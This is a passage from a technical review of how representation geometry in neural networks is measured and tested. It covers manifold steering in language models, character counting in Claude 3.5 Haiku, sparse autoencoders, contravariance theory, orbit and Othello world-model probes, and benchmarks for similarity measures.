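An evaluation score may measure the same property that the penalty trained, even under a different name. The condition number that Couéraud and colleagues report is 1 at every code exactly when their conformal penalty is zero. The edge ratios of Gropp and colleagues are close to ‖Ju‖, which their loss pushes towards 1. Such results show that the optimisation worked, but not that the penalty was a good idea. The forecasts in Osipov's study could provide that evidence, because no geometric penalty included them. Similarly, sharpness-aware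 minimisation has no term for feature-split stability, so the increase that Raju measured was not built into the loss.

Selecting an encoder for low distortion also weakens the evidence. Training 50 encoders without a geometric penalty and keeping the one with the lowest distortion still optimises for low distortion, though less efficiently than a penalty would.

A training loss can still help choose between models. Balestriero and LeCun report that LeJEPA's loss correlates strongly with probe accuracy on ImageNet, and they propose using the loss to select models without labels. But they needed labels to establish the correlation, and it may not hold in other settings. Das and Chaudhari found that changing the weight of SIGReg shifted the accuracy of LeJEPA encoders on ImageNet-100 by up to 7.7 percentage points. Changing that weight also changes the loss function, so loss values are not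 directly comparable between models trained with different weights.

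## Does the model use the geometry that is measured?

A hidden representation affects a network's output only through the layers that follow it, and those layers may not use its shape. If the weekday loop lies in two coordinates, setting all their outgoing weights to zero removes the loop's effect on the output without changing any measure of its smoothness or stability.

### One function, many hidden geometries

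*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out which hidden geometries are compatible with a given function in a two-layer linear network. The network maps an input x to a hidden vector h = W₁x, and then to an output W₂h. As in Cain's experiments, one can multiply W₁ by an invertible matrix and undo this in W₂. The hidden layer can also carry information that the task doesn't need, as long as W₂ gives it zero weight or cancels it out.

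Together, these freedoms allow almost any arrangement of the hidden vectors. In a task where the network places items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues found weights that arrange the items' hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant. The outputs were still optimal, but the similarities between the vectors no longer reflected the hierarchy.

Networks can also compute different functions from the same representation. If two networks have the same W₁ but different W₂, their hidden vectors are identical and every similarity measure gives a perfect score. One network could output the day of the week and the other the number of letters in that day's name.

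Braun and colleagues tested common measures by moving networks in small random steps through the set of weights that solve a task equally well. The RSA score between two such networks fluctuated unpredictably, whether they computed the same function or different ones. A linear probe trained at the start of such a walk soon failed, although the network's output on the task had not changed.

Noise in the weights narrows the choice between weights that compute the same function. Suppose a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output multiplies its input by 4. It can use the weights 2 and 2, or 8 and 0.5. If we add a small error e to an input, the output is wrong by 4e in both cases. But if we add independent errors with variance s² to the two weights, the error variance of the output for an input of 1 is about (2² + 2²)s² = 8s² with the weights 2 and 2, and about (8² + 0.5²)s² = 64.25s²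 with the weights 8 and 0.5.

In general, if the noise in the two layers is suitably scaled, the expected loss grows with

‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where the rows of H are the hidden vectors of the training inputs. All solutions that minimise this sum have the same Gram matrix, so they differ only by a rotation or reflection. The sum has the same form as Steck and colleagues' penalty on separate user and item vectors. Noise in the inputs, by contrast, adds a term that depends only on the product W₂W₁, so many hidden geometries remain equally good. Braun and colleagues prove that low error on new data doesn't narrow the choice either.

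They found similar freedom in a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden neurons trained on MNIST. They changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 digits formed a picture of two elephants, while the predicted class of every training image stayed the same. Other changes, such as adding neurons with outgoing weights of zero, preserved the outputs exactly. These neurons made the network more sensitive to noise in the weights, because noise turns the zeros into small numbers that let irrelevant activity reach the output.

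Braun and colleagues constructed these elephants deliberately. When they trained the same MNIST network from small initial weights, it developed a representation that reflected the digit classes. They show that one cannot infer function from geometry alone, but they don't estimate how often ordinary training produces a misleading geometry.

### What similar representations do guarantee

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. They define both by information. Two representations Z₁ and Z₂ are functionally similar for a task Y if

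I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0

which means that someone who knows one of them learns nothing more about Y from the other. They are representationally similar if the same holds with the input in place of Y. If the input determines the correct answer, two representations that carry the same information about the input must also carry the same information about the answer. The converse fails, because two networks can keep everything relevant to a task and discard different irrelevant details.

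The two papers use "functional" differently. Braun and colleagues mean the output a network actually produces, while Almudévar and Ortega mean the output an ideal readout could produce from the hidden vectors. Each conclusion is true under its own definition, as these pairs of networks illustrate.

| How the two networks differ | Same output? | Same information about the input? | Same distances? |
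|---|---|---|---|
| Only in their output weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| One hidden coordinate is ten times larger, and its output weight ten times smaller | Yes | Yes | No |
| One network has an extra hidden neuron that records brightness, with an output weight of zero | Yes | No | No |

The information in a representation also doesn't determine its geometry. A loop of weekdays in calendar order and a loop in alphabetical order both identify the day exactly, so they count as perfectly similar. Almudévar and Ortega therefore add a version that limits the observer to certain maps, such as linear ones. If a linear map turns each representation into the other without loss, any linear probe that works on one has an equivalent on the other.

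Their practical score is the share of variance in one representation that the best permitted map can predict from the other, taking the lower of the two directions. For the earlier pair X = (10p, q) and Y = (10p, r), a linear map predicts 100 of the 101 units of variance, so the score is 0.99. Yet a linear probe can recover q only from X. Every probe is guaranteed to transfer only when the score is exactly 1, meaning that nothing is lost in either direction.

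Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image networks and tested each pair by model stitching. As the representational similarity score approached 1, nearly all pairs kept more than 95% of the original accuracy. Many pairs with low scores did too, as expected if similarity is sufficient but not necessary for stitching to work. However, accuracy was measured on image classification, the task the networks had learned. High-variance directions probably carry most of the information for that task, so the result is weaker evidence about tasks that depend on low-variance directions.

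### Steering along a curve and along a line

To find out what a network's later layers do with a geometry, one has to change the hidden vectors and observe the output. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. Their experiment measures the model's own predictions, whereas Raju's label-based scores predicted only how a probe responds to steering.

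For the weekdays, the procedure was as follows:

1. Ask all 49 questions of the form "What day is four days after Monday?", with seven starting days and seven intervals.
2. Record the vector at the last token in layer 28, a late layer, and average the vectors of all questions with the same answer.
3. Fit a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, through the seven averages.
4. Average the model's output probabilities for each answer in the same way, and fit a second curve through those.
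5. Replace the vector in layer 28 with 50 successive points on the way from one day's average to another's, either along the spline or along a straight line, and record the outputs.

The outputs here are probabilities for the seven days, plus one for all other tokens. Wurgaft and colleagues measure the distance between two sets of probabilities p and q with the Hellinger distance, (1/√2)‖√p − √q‖, which runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for probabilities that do not overlap. Suppose the model gives the right day a probability of 0.9 and each adjacent day 0.05. Monday's probabilities are then 0.76 from Tuesday's, 0.97 from Wednesday's and 1 from Thursday's. The straight-line distance nearly reaches its maximum after two days, but the distance along the curve keeps growing.

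They repeated the experiment with months, letters and ages. The table's first column of results gives the correlation between distances in layer 28 and distances along the curve of outputs. The second gives how far the outputs depart from that curve during steering, measured by −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is 0 for a perfect match. In each cell, the first figure is for the fitted curve in layer 28 and the second is for the straight line.

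| Concept | Correlation with distance along the output curve | Departure from the output curve when steering |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99, 0.89 | 0.34, 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89, 0.53 | 0.36, 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999, 0.71 | 2.42, 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999, 0.36 | 5.21, 13.49 |

Along the curve, the probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day. The straight path departed from the natural outputs 2.6 to 3.0 times as much as the curved one. These ratios are safer to use than the departures themselves, because the published definition makes each departure an average along the path. An average of 5.21 for ages would mean an overlap of only about 0.5% with natural outputs, which doesn't fit the close match in the plots.

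Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for vectors in layer 28 that would produce it. The vectors they found lay closer to the fitted curve than the straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. This is useful evidence because the search did not aim for the fitted curve. But the search was confined to 32 of the directions used to fit that curve, and for weekdays the outputs have only seven free numbers. Many paths through 32 dimensions could therefore produce the same outputs, and the one found may depend on the search method.

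### How much of the match comes from the fitting?

The correlations along the curve are weaker evidence than they appear. Suppose we gave each of the 91 ages from 10 to 100 a random vector in layer 28 and a random set of output probabilities. Random points in many dimensions are all about equally far apart, so a curve connecting them in order of age would have steps of roughly equal length. In both spaces, the distance along the curve between two ages would then be nearly proportional to the number of years between them, so the correlation would be close to 1 without any meaningful geometry in either space.

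In the same example, straight-line distances would have almost no correlation with distance along the output curve. The measured correlations of 0.36 to 0.89 are therefore better evidence that the model's vectors reflect the order of the concept, although Wurgaft and colleagues present them as showing that straight lines fail.

For ages and letters, the researchers also supplied the order in which the curve connects the averages. For weekdays and months, they read the order from the angles of the averages in the first two principal components, and it matched the calendar. That match is a finding about the model, but the curve's smoothness is not, because the curve is a cubic spline, which is smooth by construction and here passes exactly through every average.

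The steering results do not have this circularity, because the fitting does not force the outputs to change smoothly between two days. But they do not show which feature of the curve matters. A path of straight segments joining each day's average to the next would also visit the days in order. If it worked as well as the spline, the benefit would come from passing through the right averages rather than from the curvature between them.

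The choice of layer may matter too. Gupta and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along a similar loop at an early layer and saw abrupt steps between the days. Few layers remain after layer 28, so the vectors there may already be close to a list of output probabilities. A smooth response at layer 28 doesn't show that the model calculates with the loop in earlier layers.

All four tasks are simple, and the model's answer is itself a value of the concept. A tendency to refuse requests or to flatter the user has no agreed list of values to average over, and it appears over many words rather than in a single next token. Wurgaft and colleagues describe both as open problems.

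They extended the method to two dimensions, using words placed on a 5 by 5 grid that the model learned from a long random walk. Steering along one side of the fitted surface changed the predicted row or column and left the other almost unchanged. They also report a correlation of 0.99 along the curve, and 0.06 along the line, for a small video model of a car in a valley. But they computed the "output" probabilities for this model from the distances between the hidden vector and the average vectors for each position, so the two geometries were bound to be related. The video frames are more convincing, because the car moved smoothly when steered along the curve, but blurred and then jumped to its destination when steered along the line.

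*The Shape of Beliefs*, which shares several authors with the manifold-steering paper, found a similar contrast in Llama 3.2. When the model was given numbers drawn from a normal distribution, its predictions for the next number approximated that distribution. The researchers then steered the predicted mean from 300 towards 700. Steering along the straight line made the spread of the predictions much too large around a mean of 500, while steering along the fitted curve kept it closer to the original standard deviation of 100.

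### Counting characters to the end of a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model's computation uses a curve in its representations. They studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not letters, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains.

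They averaged the layer 2 vectors for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among these averages, and in the space of those components the counts formed a twisting curve, somewhat like a helix. A linear probe also predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. The model does not store the count along a single straight direction, although the probe's success could have suggested that it does.

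The line width has a similar curve, and certain attention heads compare the two. An attention head takes the inner product of a vector from the current token with a vector from each earlier token, and passes on information mainly from the tokens with the largest products. A simplified example places count i on a circle at an angle of 2i degrees and width k at 2k degrees. The inner product is then cos(2(k − i)°), which is largest when the line is full. If a head first rotates the count by 10 degrees, the product peaks five characters before the end, whatever the width. If each quantity were represented by a single number, the product would be i × k, which has no peak.

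Gurnee and colleagues found this kind of rotation in the model's weights. The cosine between matching counts and widths was at most about 0.25 in the residual stream, but close to 1 after a head's transformation, with a small offset. A single head can't distinguish every number of remaining characters. In the simplified example, a head that peaks at 11 remaining characters gives the same value for 5 and 17. The model has several such heads with different offsets, and their combined output separates these cases.

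Two interventions tested whether the model uses the six-dimensional space. Deleting the space raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. For the second intervention, the researchers took a prompt in which 42 of the line's 50 characters were used and the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. They subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average for another count, much as Gupta and colleagues did with weekdays. Making this swap within the six dimensions, in three early layers, was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

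Both interventions would have worked with any arrangement of the 150 counts in those six dimensions, so they show that the model uses the space but not that it uses the curve. The evidence for the curve comes from the attention heads, whose weights line up one curve with another. Some of these heads also respond to "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes. This led to the prediction that inserting "@@" into the aluminium prompt would disrupt the line break, and it did, even though it did not make the line longer. Most of 180 other two-character strings had only a moderate effect, and the ones that disrupted the break were mainly code symbols.

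The curve would score poorly on some of the earlier measures. The cosine between the vectors for two counts is high when the counts are neighbours, negative when they are farther apart, and positive again when they are farther apart still. These ripples would lower a rank correlation between distances and differences in count, but Gurnee and colleagues show that they arise naturally when many values have to remain distinguishable in a few dimensions.

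This is the most complete account of a model using a curve, but it covers only one task, which the researchers could check exactly, in a model whose weights are not public. They also say that describing a manifold this way takes a lot of time and may be difficult for concepts that are harder to measure than a count.

### Curves seen through straight directions

Researchers often look for concepts with a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each activation vector x from a few directions in a large dictionary. It computes a code z = ReLU(xW) and a reconstruction zD, and its training loss is

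‖x − zD‖² + λR(z)

where R penalises codes with many non-zero entries. Each row of D is a direction, called an atom or feature, which researchers usually interpret as one concept.

A curved concept doesn't fit this scheme neatly. Seven atoms could each point at one day on the evenly spaced weekday circle and reconstruct all seven averages without error. But someone who inspected the atoms one by one would find seven unrelated day detectors and miss the circle that connects the days.

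Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. In capture, a small fixed group of atoms reconstructs every point on the curve, and the group is no larger than the dimension of the space containing the curve. In shattering, separate atoms cover separate stretches of the curve, as in the weekday example. In dilution, many atoms overlap and no small group is enough to reconstruct the curve. On artificial data, capture was best with about four active atoms per input and got worse with fewer or more.

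They then trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each known curve, they added atoms one at a time and measured how well the atoms together reconstructed it. Reconstruction kept improving well after there were more atoms than dimensions the curve occupies, so the autoencoders were in the diluted state. On the curve for years, some atoms responded to the last digit, becoming active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Good overall reconstruction therefore doesn't mean that any single atom describes the concept.

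Grouping atoms afterwards can recover some curves. Earlier work grouped atoms that point in similar directions, but this failed in a comparison on colours, days and temperatures. Atoms for different parts of one curve need not point in similar directions. Grouping atoms by whether they tend to be active together or exclude one another separated the three concepts much better. The test was small, with three atoms per concept, chosen using labels. Bhalla and colleagues call such grouping unreliable.

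Gurnee and colleagues had more success with a related kind of dictionary, in which ten features, with two or three active at a time, closely reconstructed the character-count curve. They had first tried to find the mechanism with probes alone and made little progress, partly because they were looking for the count along a single direction. They then found the curve through the features, although no single feature described it.

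Bhalla and colleagues also ran their grouping without labels. It recovered the known curves for temperature and colour and found a new one that seems to represent the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Steering along this new curve would be a harder test of whether a model uses the geometry than steering through the weekdays, because no one had specified the concept's order in advance.

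## Does consistent geometry show that a model has captured real structure?

If a model represents the weekdays as a regular loop, that could support three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that the geometry matches a known structure, such as the calendar. A stronger claim is that the model computes with the geometry, and the strongest is that the model has learned the process that generates its data. For a model trained on the positions of planets, the three claims would be that it has a map of the orbit, that it uses the map to make predictions, and that it has learned the law of gravity.

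| Claim | Evidence for it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The geometry matches a known structure | The days lie around a loop in calendar order | In new sentences, the order is no closer to the calendar than a random one |
| The model computes with the geometry | Moving a vector along the loop changes the answer from Monday to Tuesday | Moving the vector or deleting the loop leaves the answers unchanged |
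| The model has learned the generating process | After a few examples, the model applies the law of gravity to a new question | The model predicts orbits well but gives different answers for the same physical state |

Steering experiments already support the claim about computation for weekdays and a few other simple concepts. A claim about the generating process needs a test outside the usual data, because two representations can be equivalent on all observed data and still differ under intervention (*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, 2025).

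### From agreement to reality

The argument that consistent geometry reflects real structure starts from the fact that separately trained models often have similar representations. If the models had nothing in common except the world that produced their data, the world would be the best explanation of the similarity. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) suggest in the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* that converging models may encode statistical regularities of the world. Their evidence includes a 2018 finding that networks trained from different random starts resemble one another more when they generalise well than when they overfit. This fits the argument because there are probably more ways to memorise a training set than to capture a real pattern.

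But trained models can also share objectives and data. Lu and colleagues also report that image networks with the same training objective tend to be more similar, even across architectures, and that networks trained with and without labels diverge in their final layers. Some of the similarity therefore comes from the objective. Shared data can have the same effect. For example, Reno is slightly west of Los Angeles, but many people would guess that it is east. If most texts implied that it was east, language models trained on them would learn the same error.

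Comparing language models with vision models removes some of these shared causes, and their representations are still more similar than expected by chance, mainly in which inputs are neighbours. However, the captions in such comparisons come from people who looked at the pictures and chose what to mention. A stricter test would train models on separate sources with different known errors. If each model reproduced the errors of its own source, its geometry would reflect that source rather than the world.

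### How word counts can produce a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer a more specific rival explanation. They show that circles and lines can arise from counts of which words appear near each other. Their proof concerns word embeddings, which learn only from such counts. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j appear together in a short stretch of text, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be their separate frequencies. The embedding method represents the largest components of the matrix

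Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

The entry Mᵢⱼ is 0 if words i and j appear together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they appear together more often. With enough coordinates, the inner product of the two word vectors is approximately Mᵢⱼ.

The main assumption is translation symmetry, which means Mᵢⱼ depends only on how far apart words i and j are on some scale. January and February then have the same entry as June and July. Karkada and colleagues found that months and years in real text follow this pattern closely.

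Suppose the name of a season appears near itself 3 times as often as chance predicts, near an adjacent season 1.5 times as often, and near the opposite season 1.1 times as often. The row of M for spring is then about (1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4), and the rows for the other seasons are shifted copies of it. The principal components of such a pattern are waves that go round the cycle a whole number of times. Word counts alone therefore produce a ring of seasons. The two largest components put the seasons at the corners of a square in calendar order, each 0.67 from the centre, and the remaining one moves alternate seasons up and down by 0.27.

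With twelve months, the square becomes a rounder loop. Co-occurrence falls gradually with the distance between months, so the slowest waves are the largest, and a plot of the top two components shows a circle. The faster waves add ripples like those on the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A scale with two ends, such as historical years, gives an open curve. A linear probe can still recover the year because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, with less error as more waves are included. The same holds in two dimensions for latitude and longitude, so a map that a probe recovers from a language model may contain no information beyond the counts.

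The predicted shapes also closely matched the representations in large language models, which the proof does not cover. Language models also use context. When a prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the representations of the months formed a more circular shape from layer to layer, which could not happen with fixed word vectors.

### The counts as traces of the seasons

One can reply that the counts have this pattern because time itself has it, and an experiment by Karkada and colleagues supports this. They deleted all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia statistics, then built embeddings with 1,000 coordinates for 25,000 words. The months, excluding the ambiguous word "May", still formed a circle in the right order.

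The order survives because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues model this with a hidden time of year t:

P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ))

Here tᵢ is the time of year when word i is most common, and g is a function that is highest at zero and falls off on both sides. Averaging over the year gives co-occurrences that depend only on tᵢ − tⱼ, so the symmetry follows from the hidden variable. Co-occurrences between months fill 144 of the matrix's 625 million entries, so deleting them hardly affects its largest components. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

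The circle therefore reflects something real, but only indirectly, through what people write. A model trained on Australian texts would probably arrange the months in the same circle, with "beach" near December, and one trained on novels about a planet with ten months would produce a circle of ten. The geometry is evidence that the representation matches the calendar, but it doesn't show that the model has learned what causes the seasons.

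One test would be to train a model on a corpus rewritten so that word co-occurrences imply a false order of the months while explicit statements give the true one. If the loop of month representations followed the co-occurrences, that would be evidence against the claim that the model had learned the calendar itself.

### When a hard task forces agreement

Agreement between models could also come from the difficulty of their task. According to the contravariance principle, harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions are more alike. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove versions of this for networks that use ReLU or softplus, a smooth version of it. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map plus a shift turns one layer's vectors into the other's, and strongly aligned if individual neurons also match, apart from their scale.

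The proof relies on the bend in ReLU. Suppose one network applies ReLU to z₁ and the other applies it to z₁ + z₂. The outputs bend along different lines, z₁ = 0 and z₁ + z₂ = 0, and no linear map can move a bend from one line to the other. If two networks are weakly aligned both before and after the ReLU, their neurons' outputs must bend in the same places. This applies only to neurons whose input to the ReLU is positive for some examples and negative for others, and whose output the next layer uses.

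Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's hardness by m, the fewest neurons in a layer that any network of the same design can use and still reach a given loss. In a layer of d neurons, at least a fraction m/d must match. For example, if the layer has 1,000 neurons, at least 80% must match when the task needs 800, but at least 5% when it needs 50.

Another theorem assumes weak alignment only at the last layer. If both networks are minimal, meaning roughly that no layer has redundant neurons, strong alignment extends backwards layer by layer, except for a set of weights with probability zero. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that nobody knows whether trained networks are minimal, or whether training tends to produce the exceptional weights. They suspect that layers use many of their neurons, because larger models keep improving. Pruning would test this more directly. If one can delete half of a layer's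 neurons without raising the loss, m is at most half of d.

The elephant-shaped representations that Braun and colleagues constructed do not contradict these theorems, because their linear network had no bends in its activation function and their nonlinear one probably had far more neurons than the digit task required.

Raw CKA can be low even if every feature matches, because it is sensitive to stretching and to the number of copies of each feature. Suppose two networks compute the same 100 uncorrelated features with equal variance, but one has 1,000 copies of the first feature and the other has 1,000 copies of the second. A linear map turns each representation exactly into the other, yet their CKA is 2,098 / 1,000,099, or about 0.002. RSA has the same weakness. Yamins and Nayebi therefore propose removing copies and differences in scale before comparing networks. However, they also prove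 that a near-perfect CKA guarantees a close fit after rotation and uniform scaling.

One prediction is that linear regression between networks should track behaviour better than raw CKA or RSA when all the networks perform well. A 2024 study found the opposite, but it included many networks with random weights and poor performance, so the prediction remains untested.

In this theory, agreement comes from the shared task, so the representations of two minimal networks that solved the same hard puzzle would agree even if the puzzle described an invented world. Agreement is therefore evidence of real structure only if the task cannot be solved without that structure. The theory also covers only networks with the same task, whereas the Platonic Representation Hypothesis concerns models with different tasks.

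### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Kepler predicted planets' orbits from geometric patterns, and Newton later explained them with forces. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer takes the same step. They trained one with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Repeating the last position would have scored about 0.998 one step ahead, but the model's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that baseline's.

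They then applied an inductive-bias probe, which briefly retrains the model on a small artificial dataset whose answers depend only on the true state (here masses, relative positions and relative velocities) and tests how the model extends those answers to new inputs. Across 100 such datasets, the model often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for different states.

Vafa and colleagues also retrained the model to output the gravitational force, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r², but its predictions were poor. When they searched for a formula that fitted the predictions, they got a different formula for each of five samples. None was the true law, and one example was cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same search recovered the law every time when applied to the predictions of a simple reference method that received the true state.

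The strange formulas are weaker evidence than the poor predictions. All five samples came from the same retrained model, so the formulas probably differ because no short formula fitted, not because the model applies a separate law to each sample. The reference method also received the masses directly, while the transformer had to infer them from positions, which is hard because a small planet's mass barely affects its orbit. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by revealing two force values from each test system. In a separate test on our solar system, they rescaled the forces so that the masses did not matter, and the predictions were still poor.

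They ran a similar probe on the board game Othello, where different orders of moves can lead to the same board. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and retrained models on 100 examples. A model respects state if it gives the same label to move sequences that lead to the same board, and distinguishes states if its labels differ between boards. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The last column of the table shows accuracy on another new task, deciding which colour has more tiles. Each cell gives the figure for a network trained from scratch, followed by the figure for one that had already learned to predict legal moves almost without error.

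| Architecture | Respects state | Distinguishes states | Accuracy on tile majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23, 0.63 | 0.99, 0.80 | 76%, 79% |
| LSTM | 0.44, 0.56 | 0.68, 0.61 | 79%, 90% |
| Transformer | 0.71, 0.70 | 0.84, 0.62 | 75%, 96% |
| Mamba | 0.30, 0.68 | 0.93, 0.73 | 82%, 94% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.69 | 82%, 97% |

Models with better combined probe scores transferred worse to three tasks of this kind. Vafa and colleagues report the opposite, but they give the correlations without a sign. Recalculated from the published figures, the correlations with accuracy are −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96. For the transformer, pretraining lowered the probe scores and raised accuracy on tile majority by 20 percentage points. A low probe score in Othello therefore doesn't show that a model has learned nothing useful about the board. The orbit result is less open to this problem, because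 predicting forces is itself a test of transfer.

The pretrained Othello transformer scored 0.63 at distinguishing boards that allowed different moves, but only 0.46 when the boards allowed the same moves. It seems to have kept mainly the parts of the board that matter for legal moves, which is all its training required.

Vafa and colleagues also gave three 2025 chatbots (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions from five solar systems, with 10 of the 450 force values filled in for each. Most of the chatbots' completions were poor. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, and newer models have replaced all three, so this is weak evidence about current chatbots.

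### Restricting the model until it finds the force

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure partly to the input format. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token with a random initial vector, so the vectors for neighbouring positions started out unrelated. The trained model predicted orbits almost perfectly, but a linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86.

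Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as plain numbers and added noise to them during training to make the model robust to its own small errors. They then varied how many past positions the model received as input, and used linear probes to look for the gravitational force and the dimensions of the elliptical orbit.

| Positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
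| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The version of the model given 100 positions represented the ellipse most precisely, as in Kepler's account, while the version given two represented the force. The first version also made better long-range predictions. Both the ellipse and the force are real structure, so the geometry can match the world in either case. But if a passing star disturbed the planet, a force law would still apply and the fitted ellipse would not.

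A network that predicts the next position well from two positions has to compute something close to the force, because over a short time step the next position is approximately the current position plus the previous change in position plus a term proportional to the force. This makes finding the force less surprising. As in contravariance theory, a tighter restriction leaves fewer solutions. Also, the evidence comes from linear probes, not from the transfer test that the original model failed.

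### The same picture from different parts

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks that produce the same output but are organised differently inside. Each network receives the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so one image shows the network's entire behaviour. Their main example is a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing which ones would have offspring. Kumar and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture from new random weights, using gradient descent, until it drew the same skull.

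Kumar and colleagues then plotted each hidden neuron's activity as an image. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared early and persisted, and different neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons formed a patchwork that became symmetric only at the output. Changing a single weight in the bred network could raise or lower the mouth or make the skull wink, whereas in the trained network it distorted the picture. They call the trained network's representation fractured, because it splits one regularity into several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because features that should be independent affect one another.

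A rotation of the hidden layer might have revealed tidier features. To check this, the researchers plotted principal components instead of neurons and changed the weights in random directions, and the trained network still looked disordered. But they judged the disorder by eye and analysed only three pictures in depth. The comparison also favours the bred network, because visitors had selected its ancestors over many generations for interesting variations, while the trained network only had to copy one image. That task is probably too easy for contravariance theory to predict any agreement between the two networks.

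Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models includes an example from GPT-3. In all three trials, it correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They infer that the model used different algorithms for different objects, although a single unreliable algorithm could also explain the error. They add that larger models may stop making such mistakes and still be fractured inside. If so, only an internal test could count against their hypothesis, because correct answers would be compatible with it. For example, researchers could disable the neurons a model needs for counting pencils. If the model then also failed to count ducks but could still do other tasks, that would be evidence against fracture.

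A follow-up, *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), proposes an autoencoder-based training penalty meant to encourage the regular patterns found in Picbreeder networks. Because this penalty directly rewards neurons that look regular, changing weights or disabling neurons would be a better test of unified structure than how regular the neurons look.

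## How is a measure tested, and how is an audit set up?

Nobody knows the true similarity of two trained networks, so researchers can't check a similarity measure against a correct value. Instead, they make changes whose effects they know, or train groups of networks that ought to differ, and test whether the measure responds as it should.

### Sensitivity and specificity

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) requires a measure to be sensitive, meaning that it responds to changes that alter a network's behaviour, and specific, meaning that it does not respond to other changes.

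One test of specificity compared copies of the language model BERT trained from different random starts. PWCCA placed layer 7 of one copy farther from layer 7 of another than from any other layer in its own copy. CKA placed the two seventh layers closer to each other than layer 7 was to layer 4 or layer 10.

The sensitivity test was the deletion experiment that Davari and colleagues later described. It removed principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, and measured how well a probe could still classify the sentiment of sentences. A change counted as detectable once it exceeded the average distance between copies of the model with different random starts. Before any components were removed, the probe's accuracy was 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

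| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

By the time CKA registered the damage, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

Ding and colleagues then computed the rank correlation between each representation's distance from the most accurate one and its loss of accuracy. CKA had the highest correlation when the representations came from different layers (0.88 and 0.91 on two tasks), but the lowest when they differed in deleted components (0.75, against 0.87 for PWCCA). Ding and colleagues favour Procrustes distance, which came close to the highest correlation in both cases, though its average over all the language tests (0.58) is hardly higher than CKA's (0.56) or PWCCA's (0.54).

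A different random start can also change behaviour. One hundred copies of BERT, fine-tuned from different starts, ranged in accuracy from 0 to nearly 60% on a set of misleading sentence pairs. Applied to ordinary sentences, the three measures partly predicted these differences, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.57, so a measure that responds to the random start is not always wrong to do so. On two harder language tests no correlation exceeded 0.25, and on damaged photographs none exceeded 0.06. High similarity on ordinary inputs is therefore weak evidence that two networks will handle unusual inputs alike.

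### The ReSi benchmark

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, extended this approach to 24 measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. They test whether a measure's scores reflect:

- differences in accuracy between ten networks that vary only in their random start
- differences in the individual predictions of those networks
- the share of random labels in the training data
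- how reliably a shortcut, an artificial clue planted in the training inputs, gives away the label
- the amount of data augmentation during training
- the distance between layers of one network

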